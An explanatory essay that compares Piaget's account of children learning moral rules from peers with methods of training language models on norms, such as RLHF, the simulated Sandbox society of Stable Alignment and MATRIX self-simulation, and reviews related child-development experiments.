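# Learning Norms from Peers: Simulated Societies, Debate and Self-Play in the Training of Language Models

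## Piaget's two moralities and how language models are given norms

Developers want the text a language model produces to follow norms, or rules about what is acceptable, such as telling the truth or refusing to help with a burglary. Most developers instil these norms through approval from above. People, or another model standing in for them, score the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. In a smaller body of research, researchers put the model among simulated companions, debating opponents, negotiating partners or copies of itself, and take at least part of the training signal from what happens between them. The term *peer-like training* covers all such methods.

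The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932) that children have two moralities, the first of which gradually gives way to the second. In *heteronomous morality*, a child treats rules as fixed and binding because an authority laid them down. In *autonomous morality*, a child treats rules as agreements among equals, which people follow because of the reasons behind them and can change by consent. Piaget thought that children reach the second mainly by dealing with one another, and that adults cannot bring them there by command. Nobody has settled whether anything similar holds for language models. It depends on whether the new methods resemble dealings among equals, and on whether the norms they produce last.

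### Marbles and broken cups

Piaget began with marbles because boys taught each other the game with hardly any help from adults. He and his collaborators asked boys in Geneva and Neuchâtel to explain how to play and joined in for a round. They then asked each boy whether he could invent a new rule, whether it would be fair, whether people had always played this way, and who first made the rules.

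Younger boys, up to about nine, tended to answer that the rules had always existed and had come from grown-ups or from God. They thought a new rule would be cheating, even if every player accepted it. Boys from about ten said that a new rule was fair if the players agreed to it, and that boys like themselves had presumably invented the old ones. These opinions matched the boys' behaviour badly. The younger boys, who thought the rules untouchable, hardly kept them. Two of them might play side by side, each by his own version, and both announce that they had won. The older boys thought a vote could change the rules, but they knew them in detail and held each other to them. Piaget remarked later in the book that the heteronomous rule, however deeply respected, "is not necessarily observed in real life".

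A second set of interviews used pairs of stories. In the best-known pair, one boy opens a door on his way to dinner and knocks over a tray of fifteen cups that he could not have known was behind it. Another boy breaks a single cup while climbing for jam that he is not supposed to have. The children had to say which boy was naughtier. Younger children often chose the first boy because he broke more cups. Older children more often considered what each boy had been trying to do. Piaget called the younger children's outlook *moral realism*. The child takes the rule to exist in itself, independent of intentions and circumstances, so that even an unwitting falsehood counts as a lie.

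Piaget traced moral realism to two causes that reinforce each other. The first is that children do not separate physical law from moral law until the age of seven or eight, so they may think the sun stays away at night because it "is not allowed" out. The second is that parents impose duties whose reasons a small child cannot grasp, so the child comes to see a bath before bed as being as inevitable as the sunrise. Piaget compared the average parent to an unintelligent government that keeps adding laws despite their contradictions. He thought such orders mostly strengthen the child's egocentrism (its failure to tell its own point of view from other people's). Cooperation counteracts egocentrism, because a partner who can object forces the child to keep comparing viewpoints and so to consider other people's intentions.

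Children's ideas of justice followed a similar course. Up to seven or eight, children consider whatever an adult prescribes just, provided the adult sticks to it. Between roughly eight and eleven, they put equality above authority. From eleven or twelve, they begin to allow for circumstances, for instance by favouring younger children. Six-year-olds told Piaget that hitting back is naughty, though they did it all the time, while ten-year-olds considered it basic fairness. Piaget thought reciprocity could also develop beyond returning blows. One ten-year-old boy preferred forgiveness because revenge has no end. Piaget described phases that blur into each other rather than definite stages, and later researchers have disputed much of his account.

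### Why equals, when adults know better?

Piaget argued that children need each other to develop a sense of justice, even though adults usually have better rules than seven-year-olds do. A small child respects the parent in a way that the parent does not return. Piaget called this *unilateral respect*. It leads the child to treat every command from the respected person as a duty and to think it wrong to have a will of one's own. Even when the command is just, the child obeys because of who gave it. But justice rests on equality and reciprocity, and "can only come into being by free consent". Piaget concluded that adult authority weakens the essence of justice even when adults use it justly.

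When children are equals, neither can impose a rule on the other. They have to find terms both will accept, and they come to respect each other. Piaget wrote that once this *mutual respect* is strong enough, the child feels from within the desire to treat others as it would wish to be treated. He saw the first signs of autonomy in children who had discovered that truthfulness is necessary to relations of sympathy and trust, rather than merely learned that lying is forbidden.

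Piaget described a stage between the two moralities that matters for machines. The child decides that lies would be bad even if nobody punished them, and applies the rule to cases no adult mentioned. Piaget saw intelligence in this but only partial autonomy, because the rule still comes from outside the child. A learner can therefore generalise a norm very well and remain heteronomous.

Piaget also thought that the relation between two individuals matters more than their ages or whether they are the same kind of creature. An adult who discusses a question with a child as an equal, and who practises reciprocity instead of preaching it, has an enormous influence for the good. Among small children, however, the authority of the older child outweighs equality. Two copies of one language model are as alike as any two agents can be, but one can still hold all the power over the other.

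In *Parents and Peers*, the philosopher William Grant Ray (2025) rebuilds the argument in the terms of Immanuel Kant, for whom a person is subject only to laws that he gives himself, alone or together with others. In Ray's account, a child learns from parents to bring impulse under a rule, but cannot learn from them to recognise the rule as its own, because it is always subject to their laws. It learns this from peers. When children make rules together, each sees the other treat it as a lawmaker and comes to see itself as one. Ray criticises Piaget for leaving out what the parents contributed, since children who had never learned to subject impulse to any rule would have nothing to bring to the negotiation. The criticism fits the general argument of Piaget's book, though Piaget did allow that adult authority may be a necessary moment in development. The objection is still a good one, and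 it applies to language models too, because a model that has already learned to follow instructions from human approval brings that training into any society of peers.

Piaget used "autonomy" to describe where a rule's authority comes from, whereas the AI industry usually calls a system autonomous if it acts without supervision. He used a separate word, *anomy*, for having no rules at all, and he thought that an individual considered alone has only that. The autonomous child remains answerable to other people, arguably more so than the obedient one. A model could likewise accept the reasons for its norms and still work under full human oversight, and escaping its overseers would bring it no closer to autonomy in Piaget's sense.

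### Approval from above: how RLHF works

The standard method for giving a language model its norms is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A model fresh from its first training on large bodies of text tends to reproduce whatever was in that text, including the abuse and the bad advice. RLHF reshapes it, in a sequence that Steve Coyne (2026) sets out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*:

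1. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people known as annotators rank them by some standard, such as which is less harmful.
2. Where several annotators ranked the same answers, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developers use the rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, which can then give a score to any answer at all.
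4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model's parameters so that answers with high scores become more likely.

A common formula predicts people's rankings from the scores. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the rankings people gave. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences.

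This process only pushes the language model towards some answers and away from others. An annotator may have had excellent reasons for preferring A, but this basic version does not pass them on.

RLHF puts a model in a position like that of a child under adult approval, and Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe it as resembling a "parent-child model of correction". They are concerned more with scale than with moral development, because they do not believe that correction between two parties can scale to billions of interacting AI agents. They propose *institutional alignment* instead. They argue that human societies depend on courts, markets and bureaucracies, whose roles persist whoever fills them, rather than on everyone being virtuous, and that AI agents will need digital equivalents. For example, a labour department's AI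 might audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias. Humans would hold some of the roles, on the principle that no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself.

The essay contains no experiment on norms. Evans and colleagues support the social view of intelligence with evidence that some models solve hard reasoning problems more accurately when their working takes the form of an argument among several perspectives. This does not show that institutions would make agents honest. A courtroom is also a poor example of a relationship between equals, because the judge imposes a ruling and the parties follow a procedure that was written before they arrived. An arrangement can therefore abandon the parent-child model and still contain very little of what Piaget meant by mutual respect.

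The parental comparison is also weak because it takes for granted whose will the annotator expresses. Coyne distinguishes three roles for an annotator's judgment. Under *extension*, annotators stand in for the designers and try to answer as the designers would. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to make models follow instructions, whose researchers wrote "we are aligning to our preferences" and screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. If the designers think an annotator in this role got a case wrong, they have no reason not to overrule the judgment.

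Under *evidence*, annotators give the designers new information, either about a fact or about what a community finds acceptable. Coyne places Anthropic's early work on RLHF here, because the company let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. Under *authority*, the annotators' judgment counts because of who they are. No single annotator has that standing, but a random or representative group might acquire it, as a kind of mini-legislature, if the developers agree to be bound by its decisions. Developers cannot combine the roles freely. For example, it is incoherent to treat annotators as representatives of the public and also drop them for disagreeing with the company.

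So a reward can convey a designer's wishes, a report about the world or the decision of an assembly. Only the first is much like a parental command, and even there the annotator is closer to a babysitter following the parents' instructions. RLHF therefore need not be plain obedience to one will. But Coyne's distinctions all concern what annotators and designers owe each other. From the model's side the three cases are identical, because in each one training adjusts its parameters in response to a score. The same is true when a model applying written principles does the ranking in place of people.

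### Three questions to put to every method

If the relation between participants matters more than who they are, then a training method's label ("society", "debate", "self-play") is little evidence of whether they interact as equals. Piaget's account suggests three things to look for.

1. Can any party impose the rule? In training, the place to look is the *judge*, meaning the person or model whose score decides what training rewards. Two models may argue as equals in front of a judge whose verdict is the only thing that affects either of them.
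2. Must each party answer the other's reasons? Children learn from peers because a playmate who objects will not go away. A setup that lets an agent win by ignoring objections lacks that pressure, however much the agents talk.
3. Can the parties change the rule by consent? The older marble players could. Agents who bargain or vote under rules that researchers fixed in advance can settle individual cases, but the rules stay put.

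For ordinary RLHF the answers are yes, no and no. By Coyne's account, the closest the InstructGPT project came to an exchange of reasons was a chat room where annotators asked the researchers about difficult cases, and the model had no part in it. Peer-like methods can differ from RLHF on one of these points and not on the others, so it helps to keep the questions separate. The questions identify where the authority behind a rule lies. They don't count against human oversight, because there may be very good reasons for leaving that authority with people.

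### Four tests of whether a norm lasts

How well a norm holds is a separate question from where it came from. Piaget's younger marble players revered their rules but broke them, while a model could learn a norm from approval alone and never break it. The *robustness* of a norm has to be tested by experiment, and it has at least four parts.

The first test is *new situations*, or whether the norm holds in cases unlike those in training. The second is *pressure*, when someone in the conversation pushes against the norm by insisting, flattering or describing the case in a slanted way. The third is *changed incentives or company*, when breaking the norm becomes advantageous or the agents around the model start to break it. The last is *further training*, since developers keep training their models for other purposes, which can weaken what the models learned earlier.

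Piaget complained that schoolchildren pick up words on a teacher's authority and use them without understanding them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) raise much the same suspicion about language models. They sorted more than 600 answers to moral dilemmas, from 13 models, by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development to find out whether training produces mature judgment or only its vocabulary.

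De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that a norm can pass one test and fail another. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that in each one a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small model, Google's Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight competing arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical standpoint, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and its preferences became the reward. Although the arguments nominally compete as equals, the method is hardly peer-like by the three questions, because none of the arguments is written in reply to another, the judge's preference decides the outcome, and the researchers fixed the criteria of a good argument beforehand.

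The training made the model less sensitive to the order in which options were presented. On highly ambiguous moral choices, reversing the two options changed the original model's verdict in 14.3 per cent of cases and the trained model's in 6.6 per cent. Reordering the options is a very mild change of situation, however, and the training made the model little more resistant to pressure from users. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also used posts in which people ask for advice about a conflict, and checked whether the model took the narrator's side whichever party was narrating. It did so 45.3 per cent of the time before training and 44.0 per cent after. Its acceptance of the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent. On a set of fables with a known moral, its accuracy fell by about three points, to 53.4 per cent.

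The researchers then tried the untrained model with four chosen examples in its prompt. Order effects dropped further, to 2.1 per cent, and siding with the narrator fell to 26.8 per cent, a large improvement. But the model accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of posts, more than five times as often as before. The last two results both concern pressure but moved in opposite directions, so one of the four tests may need more than one measurement. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not try the other two tests, one of changed incentives or company and one of further training.

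## What studies of children found about learning norms from peers

Piaget based his case for peers on interviews and on watching boys play marbles. Sixty years later, Kruger (1992), in *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning*, had some children talk through a moral problem with a friend and similar children do so with an adult, and compared how they reasoned afterwards. Piaget never made this comparison, and Kruger remarked that his hypothesis had gone untested until then.

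### A friend or a mother

Kruger recruited 48 girls from Girl Scout troops in Atlanta, mostly white and middle-class, with an average age of 8.6. Each had a mother and a friend her own age willing to take part, and was randomly paired with one of them. An experimenter visited the girl at home and asked her, alone, how to settle a question of fair sharing and why. The girl and her partner then discussed two similar dilemmas by themselves until they agreed on the best solution. Afterward, the experimenter interviewed the girl alone about a new dilemma. Scorers graded the girl's reasons rather than her solution, on a scale from 10 to 50 with ten points per stage. For example, a girl who favored sharing with someone because "she's a girl" scored 10 for that reason.

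Both groups averaged about 32 points at the start. Afterwards, the girls who had talked with a friend averaged 35.3, and those who had talked with their mothers averaged 32.5. This gap is less than a third of a stage, but it is a moderate effect, about 0.6 standard deviations, because the scores varied little. Kruger reported p = 0.025 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives a value just under 0.05, the conventional limit for statistical significance. The last interview took place on the same visit, so nobody knows whether the advantage lasted the week.

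To find out what the friends did differently, Kruger also counted *transacts*, remarks in which a speaker reasons about the other person's reasoning or clarifies her own. The girls made them about equally often with either partner. But unprompted comments on the partner's ideas, such as criticisms or extensions, made up 12 per cent of a girl's turns with a friend and only 3 per cent with her mother. The mothers asked a lot of questions, and their daughters mostly explained themselves in reply.

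The differences within each group are more informative than the gap between the groups, although Kruger devised her styles of discussion after seeing the data. Among the girls paired with mothers, those who reasoned best afterwards came from pairs in which mother and daughter freely criticised and developed each other's ideas (a correlation of 0.60, or 0.44 after allowing for how well the girls had reasoned beforehand). Discussions in which the mother asked questions and the daughter obediently answered had no relation to the later score. Among friends, girls did worse when the partner kept clarifying her own ideas (a correlation of −0.54), and somewhat better when they took charge and asked the questions themselves. Girls apparently gained more from a mother who would argue than from a friend who wasn't listening, but mutual criticism between friends, which should also have helped, had no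 clear relation to how they reasoned later.

Children as young as four object less to their mothers' proposals than to those of other children. Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello (2019), in *Children's reasoning with peers and parents about moral dilemmas*, gave 72 German children, aged four or six, stories in which one character keeps a promise and another breaks it to help somebody. Each child had to agree with their mother or a playmate on how to divide five gemstones between the two characters. Nearly half of the reasons that four-year-olds gave a playmate were objections to something the playmate had proposed, compared with 7 per cent of the reasons they gave their mothers. For six-year-olds, the figures were 33 and 4 per cent.

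But in more than half of the trials with six-year-olds, the mother suggested a way out of the dilemma, which no pair of children did. For instance, the helper could push the boy on the swing and then go back to the friend on the see-saw. Mammen and colleagues did not measure how the children reasoned later, so their experiment does not show whether a child gains more from arguing with a friend or from hearing a better idea.

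### Four years at home and one year at school

For *Parent and peer contexts for children's moral reasoning development*, Walker, Hennig and Krettenauer (2000) recorded 60 children in late childhood or mid-adolescence discussing moral conflicts with a parent and with a friend. They assessed how the parents and friends talked, how well they handled the exchange emotionally and how advanced their moral reasoning was, and used these measures to predict how fast the child's own reasoning developed over the next four years. The measures for both parents and friends predicted development, though in rather different ways.

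That result is evidence against any reading of Piaget in which peers alone drive moral development. Gasser, Preisig and colleagues (2026) review it in *Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions* and conclude that discussions with either partner helped when the partner encouraged and acknowledged the child's reasoning instead of criticising it. Children progressed less when their partners lectured them. Kruger, by contrast, found that daughters gained from an exchange of criticism with their mothers and not from being questioned. She suggested that patient questioning might need longer than an afternoon to take effect. In the four-year study, the children's moral reasoning may also have partly shaped the discussions, since a child who is already thinking hard about right and wrong probably prompts better conversation from everybody.

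Gasser and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 704 Swiss children aged about ten. They randomly assigned 41 classes either to ordinary lessons or to a programme in which, over a school year, small groups discussed up to four children's books about exclusion. A teacher sat with each group but had trained to hand control of the discussion to the children. By the end, the children in the programme challenged each other more, built on each other's remarks far more often, and made fewer claims without giving a reason.

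Some of this carried over when the children wrote alone about a conflict between fairness and loyalty to friends. The average number of moral reasons per essay rose by 0.32 in the programme and by 0.06 in the ordinary classes. Essays that considered both fairness and loyalty remained rare, at 11 per cent in the programme and 9 per cent outside it. Gasser and colleagues did not test the children again after the programme ended. They also concede that the children may have noticed which sort of answer sounded good to adults, in which case part of the gain came from approval.

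### Rules that children make themselves

The discussions above all concern other people's dilemmas, whereas Piaget's marble players made rules and maintained them without adults. The nearest modern experiment is Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello's *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* (2014). They built a four-metre marble run that took three children to operate, each at a different station. They told groups of five-year-olds that marbles landing in a red bucket would win prizes, pretended not to know how the run worked, and left the room. Six groups of three played on two days. On the third day, each of these 18 children, now an expert, played with two newcomers.

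The children mostly described what was happening or gave each other orders. Only 734 of the 9,614 remarks the researchers analysed used words such as "must" or "right". These remarks were most frequent when the newcomers first saw the marble run. At that point, almost all general statements of how one must play came from the experts, who presented their way of playing as how it was done, rather than as how they had played the day before.

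One group of boys invented a rule that any marble missing the bucket had to go back to the start. The rule could only reduce the number of prizes they won, and they had already seen the experimenter count such marbles, but they followed it and all three later taught it to their newcomers. In another group, a girl wanted everyone to wait for four marbles before collecting them. Her teammates refused, and she did not pass the idea on. Göckeritz and colleagues acknowledge that these are anecdotes, but they show young children treating agreement as necessary to a rule.

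The newcomers, though, had no say in the rule. The experts presented it to them as a fact about the game, even though it was only two days old. A norm can therefore begin as an agreement among equals and reach the next children as something close to a command. Köymen, Lieven and colleagues (2014), in *Children's norm enforcement in their interactions with peers*, heard similar language when they told one child in a pair to sort objects by colour and the other to sort them by shape. Three-year-olds in particular spoke as if their own instruction were a fact.

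Yet three-year-olds can keep track of who has agreed to what. In *Young Children Understand the Role of Agreement in Establishing Arbitrary Norms*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and colleagues (2016) tested 64 of them individually with four hand puppets. One puppet proposed a rule, for example that a toy ladybird may sleep in one box but not in another, and two others agreed. The fourth puppet also agreed, argued for the opposite rule, slept through the discussion, or said it was not taking part. This puppet later put the ladybird in the forbidden box. If it had agreed to the rule, children protested that it was breaking the rule in an average of 0.94 of the four rounds. In the other three conditions, the average was never above 0.19.

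In a second experiment, with 32 children, nine of the ten parties (counting the child) favoured the rule and one puppet dissented. Children then hardly protested, whether the rule was broken by the dissenter or by a puppet that had accepted it. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds recognise a rule only when everyone agrees. This conclusion rests on 16 children per condition and the lack of a significant difference, which is weak evidence. Children averaged 0.44 protests against a puppet that had accepted the rule and none against the dissenter, which would also fit the simpler idea that a rule binds whoever agreed to it. Adults also worked all the puppets, so the experiment shows what children think agreement does, not how they reach agreement with each other.

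### Do small children defer to authority at all?

The best-known objection to Piaget comes from *social domain theory*, which Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and others developed from the late 1970s. Domain theorists distinguish moral rules, which concern harm, fairness and rights, from conventions, such as how to dress or play a game. They found that children make this distinction much earlier than Piaget's theory would suggest. By the age of three or four, children consider moral violations more serious than breaches of convention. They also think hitting would still be wrong in another place, without a rule against it, or with an adult's permission.

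If that is correct, the game of marbles was a poor starting point for Piaget, because a boy who believes that its rules came from God may still know that a teacher could not make cruelty acceptable. This also weakens the idea that children go through a long period of learning to obey and need playmates to move them beyond it.

The objection does not rule out a role for peers. Göckeritz and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Gavin Nobes, suggest that the two sides had asked different questions. Piaget found that young children doubted they could change rules made by adults or older children, whereas Turiel found that they readily believed adults could change adult rules. Neither result reveals much about rules with no authority behind them, which five-year-olds made within minutes at the marble run. *Cultural Learning Redux* (Tomasello, 2016) makes this kind of collaboration part of a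 general theory in which children help create their culture's norms as well as absorb them.

James Youniss offered a different defence in *Parents and Peers in Social Development* (1980), where he combined Piaget's ideas with those of the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan. Youniss argued that children learn from adults how to fit into an existing order, while with friends they work out procedures for getting along, such as taking turns, and come to understand each other in the process. His argument does not depend on small children being blindly obedient. A four-year-old may know that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, and still not know what to do when two children have equally good claims to the same swing.

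Domain theorists largely accept this role for peers. In a review of research on moral development, Killen and Smetana (2015) treat both families and peer groups as places where that development happens, and the Swiss school programme grew out of the same tradition. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a child understands before the arguing starts.

### Peers also teach children to fall in line

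Children learn more than fairness from each other. Schmidt and colleagues cite experiments in which young children publicly went along with a unanimous group although they knew the group was wrong. In a study that Göckeritz and colleagues describe, three-year-olds who had found out for themselves how to get a reward from a box were still influenced by how their peers did it. A 1949 study reported that within a few meetings, groups of nursery children formed habits so firm that even a dominant older child could not overturn them. Nobody in these groups held formal authority, but a majority of peers can influence a child as strongly as a parent does.

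Friendship has a similar drawback. Gasser and Malti (2012) point out that it can lead children to favour friends over others in a moral conflict, and that a friend with no commitment to morality is unlikely to strengthen another child's. In the Swiss trial, children in both sets of classes referred more often to loyalty and the consequences of losing friends as the year went on. They may have become more realistic, since older children understand groups better, but that understanding also gives them reasons to exclude someone.

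Children's views on exclusion vary with the setting. In interviews described by Learning for Justice, an American education project, every child thought it wrong to exclude someone from school. But 30 per cent thought it all right to refuse a friendship because of gender alone, and 25 per cent would let boys keep a girl out of a music club. For race, the figures were 15 and 12 per cent. The children could just as easily have learned these attitudes from parents or television as from classmates, so the interviews show only that a child can hold a fairness norm and set it aside when choosing friends or club members. Practice in arguing may help protect children from bad peer influence. Gasser and colleagues cite research in which adolescents who could disagree with a close friend and stay on good terms were less open to such influence.

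### Equal standing, or an answer to one's reasons?

Kruger's comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because friends and mothers differ both in standing and in how they argue. Li and Tomasello (2022), in *Disagreement, justification, and equitable moral judgments*, come closer to separating them. They had 129 children, aged four to five and a half, discuss with a puppet how to share things out. The puppet either agreed or disagreed with the child's ideas, and either asked for reasons or did not, in all four combinations. When the children were then given new cases, those whose puppet had disagreed with them made fairer decisions, and so did those whose puppet had asked for reasons. The puppet had the same standing in every condition, so standing cannot account for the difference. Li told Medical Xpress (2022) that the result covers fairness only, and that nobody should expect the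 same treatment to make a child more honest or generous.

Together with the mothers who argued and the friends who didn't listen, this evidence makes engagement with the other person's reasoning the more likely cause. Equal standing seems to matter mainly because it encourages that engagement, since children contradict each other constantly but rarely contradict their mothers. Piaget allowed for adults who treat a child as an equal, which is roughly what the trained Swiss teachers were trying to do. The conclusion is modest because most of these experiments measured what children said shortly after talking, not what they did later when being fair meant giving something up.

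Children also care about other people and need each other before any negotiation begins. They help others from around their first birthday, and by three they object to harm without needing a rule against it. No child could work the marble run alone, and a child who ignores every objection soon has nobody to play with. A language model placed among other models may have neither this concern nor this need. It may lose nothing if the other party gives up on the exchange, and in that case a good objection puts no pressure on it unless somebody builds that pressure in.

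## Training a model on feedback from simulated companions

Liu, Yang and colleagues thought that language models trained in isolation learn to recite stock refusals. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (2024), they built a simulated society called Sandbox, had its members criticise each other's answers, and trained another model on the records. Their method, Stable Alignment, attaches ratings to the criticisms to make the model take them seriously.

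### A hundred agents and an observer

Liu and colleagues ran three societies of 100 agents, each arranged on a ten-by-ten grid with one agent per cell. The agents ran on OpenAI models, with text-davinci-002 in one society, text-davinci-003 in another and GPT-4 in the third. The agents discussed 9,662 questions from a collection Anthropic had assembled for RLHF, including requests for help with things like theft.

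The agents follow a routine called *Back-Scatter*. The example below uses its real steps, but the question, answers and ratings are invented. Suppose somebody asks how to stop a neighbour's dog barking at night without the neighbour finding out.

1. One agent searches its memory for similar questions it has answered before, so that its opinions stay consistent, and drafts an answer. Say it recommends slipping the dog a sedative.
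2. Some of the other agents receive the question and the draft. Each rates the draft from 1 to 7 for how well it fits "shared social values" and gives a reason. One gives it a 2 because the dose could kill the dog. Another gives it a 3 because drugging a pet behind its owner's back is dishonest. They also rate how much they would like to go on talking to the agent.
3. The first agent rewrites its answer in the light of these comments. It now suggests talking to the neighbour, and keeping a log of the barking in case the council has to step in.
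4. An observer, which is a ChatGPT model without any memory, rates both versions, say 2 and 6. The new answer goes into the first agent's memory and will influence what it writes about the next noisy pet.

The simulation ends when the product of the agents' ratings for social values and engagement stops improving. Liu and colleagues built 169,000 training samples from the simulation's records, although their public releases were smaller. The training has three stages, and a single question could supply material for all of them. In the *imitation* stage, the model sees several answers to one question and learns to favour the one with the highest rating. In the *self-critic* stage, it sees a question with an answer and learns to comment on the answer. In the *realignment* stage, the prompt includes a bad answer, and the model learns to criticise it and then write a better one.

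The self-critic stage simply makes the recorded comments more probable. The other two stages use a loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) called *contrastive preference optimization*:

loss = J(best) + λ × Σ max(0, J(best) − J(i) + M × (r(best) − r(i)))

J is low when the model finds an answer probable, r is the answer's rating, and M and λ are constants. The sum runs over the worse answers in a batch, of which there were three. Suppose M is 0.5 and two answers have ratings of 6 and 2. The loss then penalizes the model unless J for the worse answer is at least 2 higher than J for the better one. If the worse answer had a rating of 5 instead, a gap of 0.5 would be enough, so training pushes hardest against the answers with the lowest ratings. Unlike basic RLHF, this method also gives the model the reasons behind the ratings, through the comments it learns to write.

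### What did the scores compare?

Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers had made by training Meta's LLaMA 7B to follow instructions. They tested it on six benchmarks. For HH, a set of 200 questions from Anthropic's collection, people scored the answers from 1 to 10. The adversarial version of HH adds a bad answer to the end of each question to push the model toward giving a similar one. The other four benchmarks measure how often a model prefers the better of the available answers: a moral action (Moral Stories), a reply that follows a moral rule of thumb (MIC), a response consistent with a duty (ETHICS), or a true answer (TruthfulQA).

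| Method | HH | HH adversarial | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before further training | 5.49 | 2.52 | 40% | 42% | 39% | 30% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 | 47% | 54% | 51% | 34% |
| RLHF (an open-source version) | 5.69 | 5.22 | 52% | 57% | 53% | 31% |
| Direct preference optimization | 6.54 | 5.83 | 63% | 61% | 57% | 36% |
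| RRHF (training on rankings) | 6.40 | 6.24 | 74% | 67% | 63% | 38% |
| Stable Alignment | 7.35 | 8.23 | 78% | 73% | 65% | 53% |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 84% | 79% | 76% | 60% |

Stable Alignment scored 8.23 on the adversarial set, against 5.22 for RLHF. Liu and colleagues trained the rival methods on the same Sandbox records, so their RLHF model also learned from the simulated society. The gap therefore shows only that Stable Alignment made better use of the records, not that learning from peers works better than learning from human raters.

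The adversarial test also resembles the realignment stage, since both put a bad answer in the prompt and require the model to recover from it. Without that stage, the score fell from 8.23 to 6.59. The model does resist this kind of pressure, but it had practised against it. The results on the last four benchmarks are better evidence that the norms carry over to new situations, because the simulation did not cover their topics.

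In the closest thing to a test of the society itself, a single agent produced all the data, with no peers to comment. The resulting model scored 7.22 on HH, compared with 7.35 with the full society and 5.49 before training, so a single agent was enough to produce over 90 per cent of the improvement on ordinary questions. The society made more difference on prompts designed to draw out toxic text, where the score (higher is better) was 10.6 before training, 11.5 with one agent and 13.7 with the full society. Neither comparison isolates the peers' contribution, because the agent without commentators also had no opportunity to revise its answers.

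### One model in every role

Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, used only one language model. A monopolylogue is a play in which one actor performs every part. In their system, MATRIX, the model answers a question and then plays the people the answer would affect.

In the paper's worked example, a user asks how to steal money from a bank, and the untrained model lists robbery, card skimming and online fraud. The same model then invents a robber, a bank employee and a policeman, each with a personality. The robber carries out the answer step by step while the others react. The model also plays a *modulator*, which rejects impossible actions, decides which characters would notice each event, and writes a short criticism after each one. At the end, the modulator summarises the damage, including danger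 to life and loss of trust in banks, and the model uses this summary to rewrite its first answer.

A scene can have up to four roles and twelve interactions, so the simulation is slow. In one timing test, an answer took 342 seconds with the simulation and about 3 seconds without. Pang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on its own revised answers, ordinary helpful answers and the dialogue from the scenes, so that it could give the better answer straight away. The scenes were necessary. A model trained only on the revised, harmless answers became so bad at simulation that its answers with MATRIX beat the original model's only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for a model trained on all three kinds of data. This may be because a model that has learned only to refuse is bad at playing harmful characters, such as robbers.

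The best-known result comes from 35 volunteers, who each compared answers to 25 harmful questions. In these 875 ratings, a MATRIX-trained model with 13 billion parameters beat the GPT-4 of the time. That is impressive for such a small model, but the test was narrow. A model should probably refuse every one of the questions, so refusing them all would have done little harm to its score. GPT-4 also tended to be curt. Asked how to burn a car to destroy evidence, it apologised in one sentence. The larger, 30-billion-parameter MATRIX model wrote four paragraphs on the law, the environment and the danger of the fire spreading, and at one point seemed to assume that the user wanted to protect the evidence. The volunteers may have preferred the MATRIX-trained model's answers as much for their explanations as for their values.

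The 30-billion-parameter model also beat Stable Alignment in 73 to 80 per cent of comparisons on four sets of questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. But the training code for Stable Alignment was unavailable, so Pang and colleagues made their own version. They used their untrained model for the peers and trained only by supervised fine-tuning on the highest-rated answers. This left out the parts of the method that had helped most against adversarial prompts.

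Pang and colleagues also offer a proof that MATRIX does at least as well as revision from a fixed criticism. The fixed criticism is their stand-in for Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its answers by written principles. The proof requires that √ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^−λ), where ξ is the highest chance, on any question, that the fixed criticism leads to an acceptable answer, and λ is a bound on how unreliable the individual simulated criticisms are. They call this condition fairly easy to satisfy. But if λ is 0.1, ξ has to be below about 0.48, so the proof does not apply if the fixed criticism works more than half the time on even one question.

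### Could either society have reached a different norm?

In Sandbox, the agents within each society had equal standing and ran on the same model, but Alpaca, the model that learned from them, did not take part. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept Alpaca's base model out of the simulation because models can deteriorate when they train on their own output. Alpaca learned from transcripts of discussions among other, mostly much larger models, and a ChatGPT observer helped supply the ratings that determined which answers it should copy.

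The agents gave each other reasons, and the drafting agent had to take them into account. This resembles the criticism of a partner's ideas that Kruger recorded among friends. But the criticism here went only one way, since commentators never had to defend their comments and the drafting agent could not dispute them.

The agents also did not choose the norm. The instructions for rating a draft said that a good answer is harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, and defined each term. The agents could work out what honesty requires when a neighbour's dog is barking, but they could not decide to value something else. Liu and colleagues say that the rule can be adapted to other requirements, but it is the researchers who would adapt it. When they ran a simulation using only text-davinci-002, which had no training from a reward model, Alpaca scored almost the same on the adversarial set (8.22).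 This suggests that much of the improvement came from the written scale.

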